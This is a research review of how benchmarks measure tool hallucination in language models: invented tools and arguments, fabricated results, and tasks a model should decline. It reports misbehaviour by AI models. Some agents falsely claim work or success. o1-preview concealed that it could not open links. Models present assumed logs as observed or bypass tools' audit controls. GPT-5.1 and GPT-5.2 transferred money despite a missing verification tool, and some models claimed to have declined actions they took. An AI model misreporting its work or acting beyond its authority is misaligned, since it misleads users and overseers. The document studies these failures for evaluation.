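# Benchmark design for hallucination in tool-augmented language models

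## Tool calls and the kinds of hallucination they allow

On its own, a language model can only produce text. A tool-augmented model can also request actions from outside software, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator, and read the results. This gives it facts that its training could not contain, like today's weather or a customer's balance. It can also make new kinds of errors, such as requesting a tool that does not exist, making up an account number, or reporting a result that no tool returned. Researchers call these errors tool hallucinations and study them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring what the model does.

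A benchmark designer has to decide whether to focus on diagnostic depth, by asking several successive questions about how a model handles one task, or on breadth, by testing the model with many different toolsets, tool results and conditions. Either way, the designer needs to know what happens when a model uses a tool and where in that process it can make something up.

### One tool-use cycle

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides tool use into five steps. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* contains a worked example of the same loop with a weather tool, which goes like this:

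1. Declaration. The developer sends the model a tool declaration: a name (`get_weather`), a description of what the tool does, and a parameter list, here a single required text field called `location`. All the declarations together make up the toolset.
2. Request. The user asks for the weather in San Francisco.
3. Call. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names `get_weather` and sets `location` to "San Francisco, CA". Then it stops and waits.
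4. Payload. The developer's own program runs the lookup and sends back the content, "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy".
5. Answer. The model reads the payload and tells the user that San Francisco has 15 degrees and some cloud.

The model only writes a request, which other software carries out or fails to carry out. The trajectory, the full record of messages, calls, payloads and final answer, therefore shows what happened, and a benchmark can compare the model's statements with it.

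Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write the cycle as three functions:

(τ, c) = M_call(q, s, T)

z = τ(c)

y = M_resp(q, s, c, z)

Here q is the user's request, s the developer's standing instructions, T the toolset, τ the chosen tool, c the call, z the payload and y the answer. The model M performs the steps in the top and bottom lines, and the tool performs the step in the middle line.

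A model may skip the tool call and make up the tool's output itself. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) calls this tool bypass. If the model does write a call, it can invent the tool's name, or it can use a real name and invent the arguments. For example, Anthropic warns developers that when a user asks only "What's the weather?", the model may write a call with `location` set to "New York, NY".

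The model doesn't write the payload, but the payload can mislead it. A tool may return an error, junk or nothing. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an `is_error` flag that developers can use to mark a failed call. The flag is optional, and a result with no content is also valid, so a failure can reach the model unlabeled. In its answer, the model can then contradict the payload, add to it, or claim to have taken actions that aren't in the record.

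When a model makes up an argument for a tool call, the resulting error can look like a finding from the data. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory-data assistant, built on Qwen3-32B, with twelve analytics tools that accepted any text as an argument. When asked about quality problems at the bonding station, the model made up a plausible identifier for the station. The tool worked, but the query matched zero rows. The model interpreted the empty result as "no failures recorded" and wrote a fluent, confident summary describing the station's quality as excellent. In a controlled follow-up with 72 tool calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifier values.

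### What counts as a tool hallucination

A tool hallucination is a tool call, or a statement about a tool or its result, that has no basis in the toolset, the user's request or the payload. Whether content has a basis is a separate question from whether it is true. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of tool-based answers, includes faulty examples made by changing the payload and keeping the model's answer. One answer gives the red, green and blue values of a colour as 184, 147 and 115, which matches the payload the tool returned. Changing the payload to 95, 72 and 54 makes the same answer a hallucination.

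Language models can hallucinate without using a tool. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements" and gives the example of a chatbot that produced three different titles for one researcher's dissertation, all wrong. Someone has to know the real title to catch that error, but can usually catch a tool hallucination just by reading the trajectory.

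A plain mistake differs from a hallucination because the model makes nothing up. It has what it needs but handles it badly, for example by picking the weaker of two suitable tools or sending the text "2" where the tool requires the number 2. The boundary between mistakes and hallucinations is unclear, and researchers have drawn it in very different places.

A false statement is a lie only if it is made knowingly and with intent to deceive. The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a likely example. Researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model's written reasoning acknowledged that it could not open web addresses, but it did not tell the user. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that models rarely state an intent to lie in their reasoning and then lie. Observers more often find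 falsehoods that happen to serve the model. Most benchmarks sensibly do not assess motive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), for example, checks only whether an agent's report of its work matches its own tool records, without inferring intent. Such a test cannot distinguish lies from innocent inventions, but both misinform the user equally.

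### From imagined tools to a four-type classification

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the earliest influential count of hallucinated calls, was narrow. It collected 1,645 calls to machine-learning software from three public libraries and asked models to write the right one for a described task. It parsed each response into a syntax tree, a diagram of the code's parts, and searched its database for a match. It classed a call that matched nothing as a hallucination, "an entirely imagined tool", and a call to a real but wrong interface as an ordinary error. Without documentation, the GPT-4 of the time wrote imagined calls on 36.55% of tasks from the TorchHub library and 78.65% of those from TensorFlow Hub. With the correct documentation page in the prompt, the TorchHub figure fell to 0.53%, while ordinary errors rose from 24.7% to 33.33%.

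The measure is easy to run and needs no human judgement, but it depends on a complete database, since a real interface missing from it would count as imaginary. For the third library, HuggingFace, the database held 925 of roughly 200,000 models, so Patil and colleagues checked most systems there only for the right subject area. Winston and Just, in *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, later sorted Gorilla's published outputs as software testers would. They put outputs with an imagined tool in the same category as outputs with no tool, because neither gives the user anything that runs. That category held 178 of 1,775 outputs, compared with 267 that had a wrong tool. The grouping is adequate for repairing these systems, but it hides whether a model invented a tool or named none, which is the distinction that matters for honesty.

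*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines tool hallucination much more broadly. It sorts faulty calls into four types and introduces RelyToolBench, a benchmark designed to provoke them. In its running example, a football fan asks about Lionel Messi's career, and the model has a tool called `transfer_search` that requires a `name`.

| Type | What the model does | In the Messi task |
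|---|---|---|
| Tool type | Calls a tool unrelated to the task, or one that the toolset lacks | Calls `google_translate`, or an invented `get_info_for_footplayer` |
| Tool timing | Repeats a call with identical inputs and outputs | Sends `transfer_search(name="Messi")` a second time |
| Tool format | Writes broken structure, a wrong parameter name or a wrong data type, or omits a required parameter | Sends `transfer_search()` or `transfer_search(player="Messi")` |
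| Tool content | Fills a parameter with an invented value | Sends `transfer_search(name="Cristiano Ronaldo")` |

Simple rules can catch a missing parameter or broken structure. Checking for relevance and invented content requires reading the response, and for this Xu and colleagues use a judge, a language model that labels another model's responses.

Much of the format row would count as plain error under Gorilla's definition, and that seems the better reading, because a model that forgets a required field has made nothing up. Developers can also prevent most of these errors automatically. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the model's output, as it writes, to text that fits the declaration. The tool's name is then always real and every argument has the right type, so the setting also prevents invented names. It does not prevent invented content, because "Cristiano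 Ronaldo" is valid text. OpenAI's version of the setting adds a small risk, because the developer must mark every field as required and can permit a blank only by listing "null" as an allowed value. If the developer forgets to list it, the model cannot make a valid call without filling in every field.

### After the call

All four types cover errors made up to the point where the model has written its call. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) also stops there, recognising hallucinations of tool selection and tool calling in the execution stage. A model can avoid all of these errors and still misinform the user in its final message, which is the only part most users read.

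Ivanov and colleagues built ToolHACE to fill that gap. They label an answer as a mismatch when it contradicts the payload and as overgeneration when it adds content the payload does not support. In one example, they delete the red and blue values from the colour tool's output, and the answer includes them anyway. A third label, "missing tool", covers answers that claim or offer an action no available tool can perform, such as booking a table when there is no booking tool. The last category, undergeneration, covers answers that leave out something the user needed. Such omissions can do harm, but they fit poorly under hallucination because they involve no claim.

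The other gap concerns a model's statements about the work it has done. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task over many tool calls, usually ends with a report, which can be false even when every call was sound. Smyth and colleagues give the example of an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. They call this "overclaiming" and distinguish it from hallucination, which they say concerns the input or facts about the world. But overclaiming belongs under the same definition, because the agent's tool records are part of its input by the time it writes the report, and a claim that contradicts them has no more basis than an invented balance.

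*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, found that agents misrepresented their own actions in 10.3% of cases and their tools or capabilities in 3.1%. Some misrepresentations are closer to carelessness than to invention. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had taken all of these actions, but the report was false because it had pushed to a branch in the wrong repository and the requested update never arrived.

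### Hard cases

Default values are the most common source of dispute. Anthropic describes the New York guess as the model inferring "a reasonable value". Xu and colleagues instruct their judge to treat a value that only the user can supply, such as a product ID or flight number, as untruthful if it never came up, but to accept values that the conversation implies, such as a search keyword or page number. By that rule, requesting page 1 of some results passes, but New York fails because nothing in "What's the weather?" implies that city. A user in Denver gets a fluent answer about the wrong city. New York would be legitimate if it had a source, such as a declaration that names it as the default city. Telling the user about the assumption helps a good deal, but the call is still a guess.

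The rule is useful when a guess seems less harmless. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a user asked for the translated document "for the job in the project" without naming the job or the project. A version of Llama 3.1 called the tools with `project123` and `job123`. The test environment replied as though both existed, and the model told the user it had successfully retrieved them. After being trained to hold back from such guesses, the model instead tried to list the user's projects, found that it lacked an access token, and went back to the user.

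The four-type classification looks weakest on repeat calls. Xu and colleagues count a second call with identical inputs and outputs as a hallucination of timing, but the model can't check whether the outputs match until it has made the second call. Weather and stock tools return different outputs for the same input over time, as *Firefly* (2026) notes, so a second call can be correct. After an error, a retry may follow the tool's instructions, since Anthropic advises developers to write messages such as "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds." A pointless repeat wastes money and time, but its arguments have the same basis as they had in the first call, so it is better classed as a mistake than as a hallucination. The rates Xu and colleagues publish include these repeats.

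A model can fabricate an answer even when it repeats a tool's output exactly. Sethi and colleagues imagine a user who asks for an account balance. The tool reports success but returns `#Zx!!`, and the model answers, "The current balance is #Zx!!." A checker that only compares the answer with the payload finds a perfect match. Sethi and colleagues rightly count the answer as fabrication, because the model has presented something as a balance that plainly is not one. They define a validity test on the payload, V_q(z), which equals 1 if z holds usable data for the request q and 0 otherwise. Only a payload that passes can support an answer. If the model repeats the characters but warns that they may be corrupted, Sethi and colleagues label the response "hedged" and do not count it as fabrication.

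The last case is the reverse, where the answer is true but the model misreports how it got it. Suppose a model knows a country's capital from training, makes no call, and tells the user that it looked the answer up. The capital is right, but the statement about the tool is a hallucination. If the model had given the capital without mentioning a search, that would have been fine unless the developer had told it to use the tool. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose faults in cloud systems, describes a more dangerous version. A model writes that it cannot call the tools and will assume the log shows a refused connection, then treats that assumed log as something it observed in its final diagnosis. Even if the diagnosis is correct, an engineer who trusts it would wrongly believe that someone had checked the log. Healy and colleagues point out that bypassing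 a tool also bypasses its security and audit controls.

### Why accuracy hides the difference

The usual scoring method gives a model 1 if its final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. In the corrupted balance example, a model that truthfully reports that the account service returned an unreadable value scores 0, and so does a model that makes up a balance of $4,182.30, because neither has given the correct balance. Sethi and colleagues make this criticism of the main tool-use benchmarks, which score planning, calls and final answers and so cannot distinguish a truthful failure report from a fabrication.

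Scoring often favors guessing over abstaining. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while "I don't know" scores zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the best strategy under such grading is never to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that this holds even when the model is uncertain about the answer key. The proof assumes a finite list of possible responses and that every answer key the model considers possible gives a 1 to at least one response other than an abstention. The non-abstaining responses' chances of scoring 1 therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a chance above zero and beats abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, conclude that accuracy-based evaluations inadvertently reward unwarranted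 guessing.

When a tool call fails, how much accuracy scoring rewards a model for inventing a result depends on what the tool was supposed to return. The probability p of guessing an account balance to the cent is practically zero, so a model that invents a balance scores the same as one that reports the failure. A flight's status has only a few possible values, so a model that says "on time" whenever the lookup fails will often be right, and it will score higher than a model that reports the failure.

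A benchmark that scores only outcomes also misses hallucinated tool calls in runs that solve their task. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 trajectories of coding agents and found at least one hallucinated tool call in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. The affected successful runs averaged 3.1 such calls each.

Benchmarks should judge a model's conduct against the tools and information it had. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) does this by starting each test after a tool has failed and scoring only whether the final report fits the evidence. With this approach, the designer must decide for each task what the toolset, request and payload can support. For some tasks they support no answer, and the model should get credit for saying so.

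## Tasks that an honest model must decline

To make a task that no model can complete, a benchmark designer usually starts with one that works and takes something away, either a tool from the toolset or a detail from the user's message. The argument for scoring models on such tasks goes like this:

1. The task needs a certain tool or fact.
2. The designer has removed it, and nothing that remains does the same job.
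3. So no correct call exists.
4. So any call, or any confident answer, is a hallucination.

Three such benchmarks, ToolBeHonest, SimpleToolHalluBench and ToolMATH, all depend on some version of this argument. It is attractive because the designer knows the right response in advance without having to work out a correct answer. But if a premise is false, the benchmark counts reasonable behavior as a hallucination.

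### Where the argument can fail

A model may not need a missing tool to complete a task. If it tells a joke without a joke tool, for example, it has not hallucinated anything. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) introduced FAIL-TaLMs, a benchmark with 906 real tools and 1,749 tasks, in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*. In 575 of the tasks, they withheld a necessary tool and noted whether a person could easily do what the tool does. Where a person could, as with telling a joke or adding 1 and 1, GPT-4o still passed 44% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41%. Where a person could not, as with simulating a rocket launch, the models passed 11% and 9%.

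Whether a question requires a tool also depends on the model. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as needing a tool for a question if it gets the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. A single label per question would therefore be wrong for some models and would go out of date as models improve. Designers can largely avoid this problem by using questions about live or private data.

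A task may still be solvable when a tool is missing, because another tool may do the same job. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) found this in *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?* when they swapped out tools automatically. In one task, a user wanted unique identifiers for a database, and the swap replaced a tool that generates them with another supplier's tool that does the same.

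Removing a tool may also leave the model with enough information to answer. In another of their tasks, a user asked for synonyms of "plethora" after the dictionary tool had been removed. The tool's earlier output, still in the conversation, listed "glut", "myriad" and "slew", so a model could have given a correct, sourced answer. Deleting a detail from the user's message can also leave the task possible. When Yang and colleagues' method cut "I would need 50 GUIDs in total" from a request for document identifiers, the tool could still run because the number was optional and defaulted to 20.

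The last step of the argument is weak even when the premises hold, because a model can use a call to look for what is missing, as the retrained Llama 3.1 did when it tried to list the user's projects. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this well by separating tools that look things up, tools that check something and tools that change something. Only calls to tools that change something can count against a model.

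### A worked case: Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues took tasks from API-Bank and ToolBench, two earlier collections of tool-use tasks, and tried to make them impossible to complete. They either replaced the relevant tools with similar ones that did not fit the request, or had a language model rewrite the user's message so that it still sounded natural but lacked something the tool call required. Two of the researchers then reviewed the results and removed tasks that a model could still complete or that the rewriting had garbled. This left 1,610 tasks, 900 with replaced tools and 710 with missing details.

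The model received the conversation and the list of tools, and had to say, yes or no, whether it could address the request by making a call now. About half the items were undamaged originals, which served as control tasks. The right answer for these was yes, so a model that always said yes scored about 50%.

The models are now of historical interest. The early ones included Llama 2, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and Yang and colleagues later added GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the later models, which were given no worked examples or special instructions.

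| Model | API-Bank, tools replaced | ToolBench, tools replaced | API-Bank, details deleted | ToolBench, details deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 76.5 | 88.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.8 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.1 | 72.6 | 77.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 69.5 | 52.6 | 50.2 |

The smaller models noticed a missing tool far more often than a missing detail, and Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance on missing details. People given the same material scored 81.11% on a subset. They disagreed with the answer key on nearly a fifth of those items, which is a reason to be cautious about the key.

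Yang and colleagues also report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the model's "no" answers that are right, and recall, R, is the share of damaged tasks to which it says no:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that always says yes gets an F1 of 0, while one that always says no gets about 67 out of 100, because its recall is 1 and its precision is about 0.5. After seeing four worked examples, Llama-2-13B said no to every API-Bank item, and Claude 3 went from 84% yes to 99.5% yes on the ToolBench test of deleted details. Benchmarks should therefore report accuracy alongside F1.

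A model can also be right to decline but give the wrong reason. Yang and colleagues asked models to explain their answers and had GPT-4 judge the explanations. GPT-3.5-Turbo spotted only 52 of the deleted details and gave a valid reason for 48% of those. In one conversation, the user had withheld a password. The model said it lacked an access token, but it could have used one of its tools to get the token if it had had the password. GPT-4 spotted 273 deleted details and explained nearly all of them correctly, though it was judging its own explanations. People agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on 82% of a sample of GPT-3.5-Turbo's explanations.

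Finally, they tried a prompt that takes the model through the user's goal, the data needed, the tools available and the details supplied before it answers. With this prompt, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 57.6% to 75.9% on ToolBench tasks with deleted details, but fell from 77.7% to 69.6% on those with replaced tools.

### Asking a model and watching it

A yes-or-no question includes a hint that something may be missing, which users don't give. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second version without the question. They told the model to respond to the user and write any call in square brackets, then checked whether it made one. GPT-4's F1 for replaced tools fell to 77.18.

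It would be natural to conclude that asking directly gives a flattering score, and that real behaviour is always somewhat worse. FAIL-TaLMs suggests that the relationship is messier. Treviño and colleagues asked each model whether it had enough information and the right tools, and counted "no" and "I don't know" as awareness of a gap. They also ran a version in which the model could put questions to a person while it worked. The two measures came apart in both directions:

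- With details missing from the request, GPT-4o admitted to a gap in only 21% of tasks, but went to the person for help in 58%.
- With a tool missing whose job a person could easily do, Claude 3.5 Sonnet admitted to a gap in 51% of tasks, but asked for help in only 19%.

So GPT-4o behaved better than its answers implied, and Claude behaved worse, at least where a person could have helped.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues looked for the same gap inside four small open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model needed a tool to answer a question. The models called a tool they did not need, or failed to call one they needed, in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases on arithmetic and 30.8% to 41.8% on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. In the two models they traced in detail, most of these errors occurred where the probe had correctly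 predicted whether a tool was needed but the model did the opposite.

They call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, since a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Still, letting the probe decide whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator reduced mismatches on unseen arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%.

A benchmark that uses direct questions measures whether a model can recognise a gap when the question raises the possibility. This is useful because a model that fails even then probably cannot do the task. But the score sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how the model will behave when a user simply asks for something. To find that out, a developer has to run the model on such requests and read what it does.

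### The possible correct responses

A model that makes no tool call has not necessarily behaved well, because it may have made up an answer instead. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of response. It starts from human-written questions in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls, and keeps those that a model could not answer from its training. Each question has up to three versions: the original, one that lacks a required value, and one that asks for something related that the tool cannot provide. In the third version, for example, a model might be asked for students' grades when its database of student records does not include them.

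| Response | When it is right | Questions in When2Call where it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | A suitable tool exists and the user has supplied what it requires | 1,295 |
| Ask the user | A suitable tool exists but a required value is missing | 1,062 |
| Decline | No available tool fits the request | 1,295 |
| Answer directly | The model reliably knows the answer and does not pretend to have looked it up | 0 |

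For open models, Ross and colleagues wrote out all four responses and recorded which one the model assigned the highest probability. For closed models, which do not expose those probabilities, they had the model write freely on 300 of the questions and used a judge to classify the result. The two methods can give quite different scores. An 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on similar data got an F1 of 52.4 by the first method and 66.1 by the second, apparently because it had learned its own ways of phrasing a refusal.

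GPT-4-Turbo did best among the closed models, with 64.3% correct, and GPT-4o got 61.3%. Ross and colleagues also report how often models wrote a call when they had no tools, which is the clearest kind of tool hallucination. GPT-4-Turbo did this 22% of the time, GPT-4o 26% and GPT-4o mini 41%. These rates are rough because only 18 of the 300 questions came without tools. On the full set, Llama 3.1 8B chose a call for 67% of the questions without tools.

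Models in the Qwen 2.5 and xLAM families often correctly avoided calling the tool but were very unlikely to say that they could not help. They answered directly or asked a pointless question instead, and a test that checked only for tool calls would have passed these responses.

The zero in the table is the benchmark's main simplification, which Ross and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that a direct answer is always a hallucination. This is reasonable for questions about live data but not for arithmetic, so they filtered out questions that a model could answer without a tool. When2Call therefore cannot test whether a model can identify the questions it can answer correctly on its own.

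FAIL-TaLMs shows that models can also respond by making an assumption and carrying on, which the table leaves out. When a user asked "How is the stock performance today?" without naming a company, some models took the question to be about the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Treviño and colleagues call this "unexpected success" if the model indicates that it has enough information and a panel of GPT-4o judges passes its answer. GPT-4o achieved this on 33% of the requests with missing details. The S&P 500 is a fair reading of the stock question, but the judges only decided whether the response solved the request as written, so a lucky guess about which city or account the user meant could pass too.

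Asking is often the better choice if someone is there to reply. With a person available, GPT-4o's pass rate on requests with missing details rose from 36% to 61%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 31% to 61%. When tools were missing, having a person available made almost no difference, even where the job was easy.

### Results from 2026

Newer benchmarks have improved the construction of these tasks, and newer models still fail many of them. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, object that a similar-looking replacement tool does not guarantee an impossible task. Their method is to have three strong models solve the original task, and then remove the tools that all of them used. If S_j is the set of tools used in the jth successful run and T is the toolset, the model under test receives

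T′ = T \ (S_1 ∩ S_2 ∩ S_3)

This produced 1,036 tasks. The fact that three models all used a tool does not prove it was necessary, so two people checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. Of the other 15, eight had a substitute tool, two already had the missing value in the user's request, and five were unclear. Yang and colleagues found the first two weaknesses by hand as well.

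The instructions told each model to check whether the task was possible and to reply "STOP" if it was not. GPT-5.5 still carried on in 23.5% of cases on average, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Using one model to plan and another to act brought the rate as low as 2.6%. But Cheng, Cai and colleagues tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that rejected every task would have scored even better.

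A model that continues with an "impossible" task is not always hallucinating. Cheng, Cai and colleagues list hundreds of cases in which a model completed such a task correctly, and suspect that the models had memorised answers from public datasets. Their count is doubtful because, for every model and dataset, it equals the number of runs in which the model failed to stop, which would mean that every one of those runs was correct. Their hand check of 100 such cases is more informative. In 91 of them, the model answered without the required tools. This broke an explicit instruction not to substitute its own knowledge, but whether it misled anyone depends on whether the answer was right and how the model presented it.

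AgentAbstain measures conduct better because it checks what a model does as well as what it tells the user. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one respect, so that the model should act in one and hold back in the other, either by declining or by asking for clarification. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always declines scores zero. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%.

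Missing details are still harder for models to notice than missing tools. The 17 models averaged 67% when the toolset was inadequate and about 51% when the request lacked a required value. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7% and 69.4%. A plausible reason is that a model missing only a value can easily make one up and call the tool, but it has nothing to call when the tool itself is missing.

On tasks they should have declined, the models declined and told the user so in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% they took no harmful action but never told the user about the problem, and in 19.7% they went ahead without objection. The remaining 2.6% are the most worrying, because the model took the action, or delivered what it should have withheld, and then told the user it had declined. A yes-or-no question about whether the task was solvable would not detect this. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both acknowledged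 that the tool for verifying a payment was missing, then transferred $500 anyway.

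## Successive questions about one task: the ToolBeHonest design

A model that accepts an impossible task may have failed to detect that anything is missing, or it may have detected a gap but misidentified what is missing. These errors need different fixes, and a yes-or-no question about whether the task is solvable can't distinguish them. In *ToolBeHonest*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask up to three increasingly specific questions about each task. They call this the benchmark's depth. Its breadth is the range of toolsets they designed to induce errors.

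The benchmark has 700 samples in seven tasks, annotated by hand over several rounds. In their comparison of benchmarks, Ross and colleagues list it as including both requests that one of the tools fits and requests that none fits, so a model cannot get full marks by declining everything. They also list it as having no requests in which the user leaves out a necessary detail. This is a serious omission because models often fill in such details themselves.

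### Three levels, one example

The levels are:

1. Solvability detection. Can the toolset complete the task?
2. Solution planning. What are the steps, in order, and which tool does each one use?
3. Missing-tool analysis. If the task is unsolvable, what tools does it need and what would they do?

At Level 2, Zhang and colleagues provide a marker called `UnsolvableQuery`, which the model selects as it would a tool to show that a step has no tool. The model therefore has to commit to a specific point where the plan breaks down.

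In an invented example, a user writes, "Find the video of Tuesday's council meeting and give me a transcript." The toolset contains `find_video`, `extract_audio`, which saves the sound from a video, and `translate_text`, which translates written text, but it has no tool that transcribes speech.

| Level | Correct response | Faulty response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Solvability | The toolset cannot complete the task | The toolset can complete the task |
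| 2. Plan | `find_video`, then `extract_audio`, then `UnsolvableQuery` | `find_video`, then `extract_audio`, then an invented `transcribe_audio` |
| 3. Missing tool | A tool that takes recorded speech and returns the words as text | A tool that translates recorded speech into another language |

A model can pass Level 1 for the wrong reason. It might say that the task is impossible because it thinks `find_video` cannot reach council recordings. Level 2 would reveal this error, because the model would put `UnsolvableQuery` at the first step. A developer who trusted the model's reason would look for a better video search tool when the system needed a transcriber. GPT-3.5-Turbo had this weakness in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

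Level 2 also shows what kind of hallucination a wrong "yes" at Level 1 would lead to. Of two models that gave this answer, one might plan to call `transcribe_audio`, which does not exist, and the other might plan to pass the audio file to `translate_text`, which exists but accepts only text.

Level 3 catches a model that correctly locates the gap but misunderstands what is missing. This level is the least like ordinary tool use, since models seldom have to write a specification for a tool they lack. But a model needs the same knowledge to tell the user what is missing, and a vague "I can't do that" is much less useful than "I can get you the audio, but I have no way to transcribe it."

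### Scoring text against text

A solvability verdict either agrees with the annotators' label or does not. Descriptions of a missing tool are harder to mark, because two people could describe the same transcriber in quite different words. The public code for ToolBeHonest (2024) scores responses with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

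sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors for two texts point the same way and is close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The code reports scores for each level, task and toolset scenario, along with an overall score. For Levels 2 and 3, it also counts five types of error.

This kind of scoring takes little compute and gives the same result every time, which a judge may not. However, it responds to shared subject matter as well as to function. "Turns speech into text" and "turns text into speech" use the same words, so an embedding model may place them close together even though only one of the tools would help the user. Marking plans is difficult for a different reason. A task can sometimes be broken into steps in more than one way, so a sound plan may not match the one the annotators wrote.

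### Three ways to tempt a model

Zhang and colleagues sort their toolsets into three scenarios. The council example can be adapted to each of them:

- Missing necessary tools. Nothing in the toolset can transcribe speech, so the model may invent a tool that does.
- Potential tools. The toolset also gives access to the computer's operating system, where the model could install transcription software, but it should not do so.
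- Limited functionality tools. There is a transcriber, but it accepts at most ten minutes of audio and the meeting lasted three hours.

The operating-system case comes from ToolBeHonest itself, which warns in its documentation that using such an environment could have serious consequences. It tests something different from the other two cases, because a command line can transcribe a recording. A model that calls the task solvable may therefore be right about what is possible and wrong only about what is allowed. Whether that is a hallucination depends on what the model was told. If the instructions forbid the command line, using it is disobedience. If they don't, the benchmark scores the model against a rule it was never given. The "unsolvable" label is also dated, because developers now routinely give coding agents a command line and expect them to use it.

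Limited tools also make the annotators' job difficult because a task meant to be unsolvable may have a workaround. If `extract_audio` could save part of a recording, a model could cut the meeting into eighteen pieces and transcribe them one at a time. The task would then be solvable, but a model that solved it would lose marks. Yang and colleagues had to remove tasks with loopholes like this by hand. Such loopholes are a good reason to rely on human annotators, as Zhang and colleagues did, although that approach can't scale much beyond 700 samples.

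### Results from 2024

The published scores date from mid-2024 and are now of historical interest. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored highest, with 45.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-4o with 37.0. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), reached 32% of Gemini's score, or between 14 and 15 points.

The seven tasks average 100 samples each. If each sample is scored as right or wrong, a score of 40% on 100 samples has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The overall difference between Gemini and GPT-4o is probably real, but a difference of the same size on a single task could easily be chance.

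Zhang and colleagues traced most errors to judging whether a task was solvable, though this seems to apply mainly to the open-weight models. The proprietary models had more trouble with what they call instrumental reasoning, roughly the choice of means to an end. If that reading is right, the open-weight models needed to learn to check whether a task was possible, while the proprietary models more often got past that step and then made mistakes with the tools. A single solvability score would have shown only that one group did better.

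Larger models did not always score higher, and Zhang and colleagues put more weight on training data and on how a model responds. Later work on actual calls also found that larger models did not always do better. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, Akash and Gupta counted calls to nonexistent tools in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose from 0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.87% at 14 billion, then fell back to 0% at 32 billion. The smallest model's 0% does not show that it chose useful tools, because this measure does not count a call to a real but useless tool as an error.

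Akash and Gupta also tested five of Anthropic's 4.x models and found no invented tools in 2,599 calls. This puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 0.115%, using the approximation 3/n for zero events in n calls. Some recent models therefore almost never invent a tool's name under ordinary conditions. But the AgentAbstain results showed that they still often accept tasks they should decline, so the solvability question is still the most relevant part of ToolBeHonest.

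The finding on reply length is harder to interpret. Open-weight models scored lower when their replies were long, while proprietary models did well with longer reasoning. Long replies may be a symptom of misjudging the task, because the model then writes out an invented solution, whereas a model that has judged the task correctly can use the extra words to check each step. Researchers have since looked for a cause by changing the reasoning itself. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that strengthening reasoning through training increases tool hallucination.

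### When one error counts three times

A model that wrongly classifies the council task as solvable will not write `UnsolvableQuery` or describe a missing tool, so it loses marks at every level for one error. This helps explain the low totals and makes them difficult to interpret.

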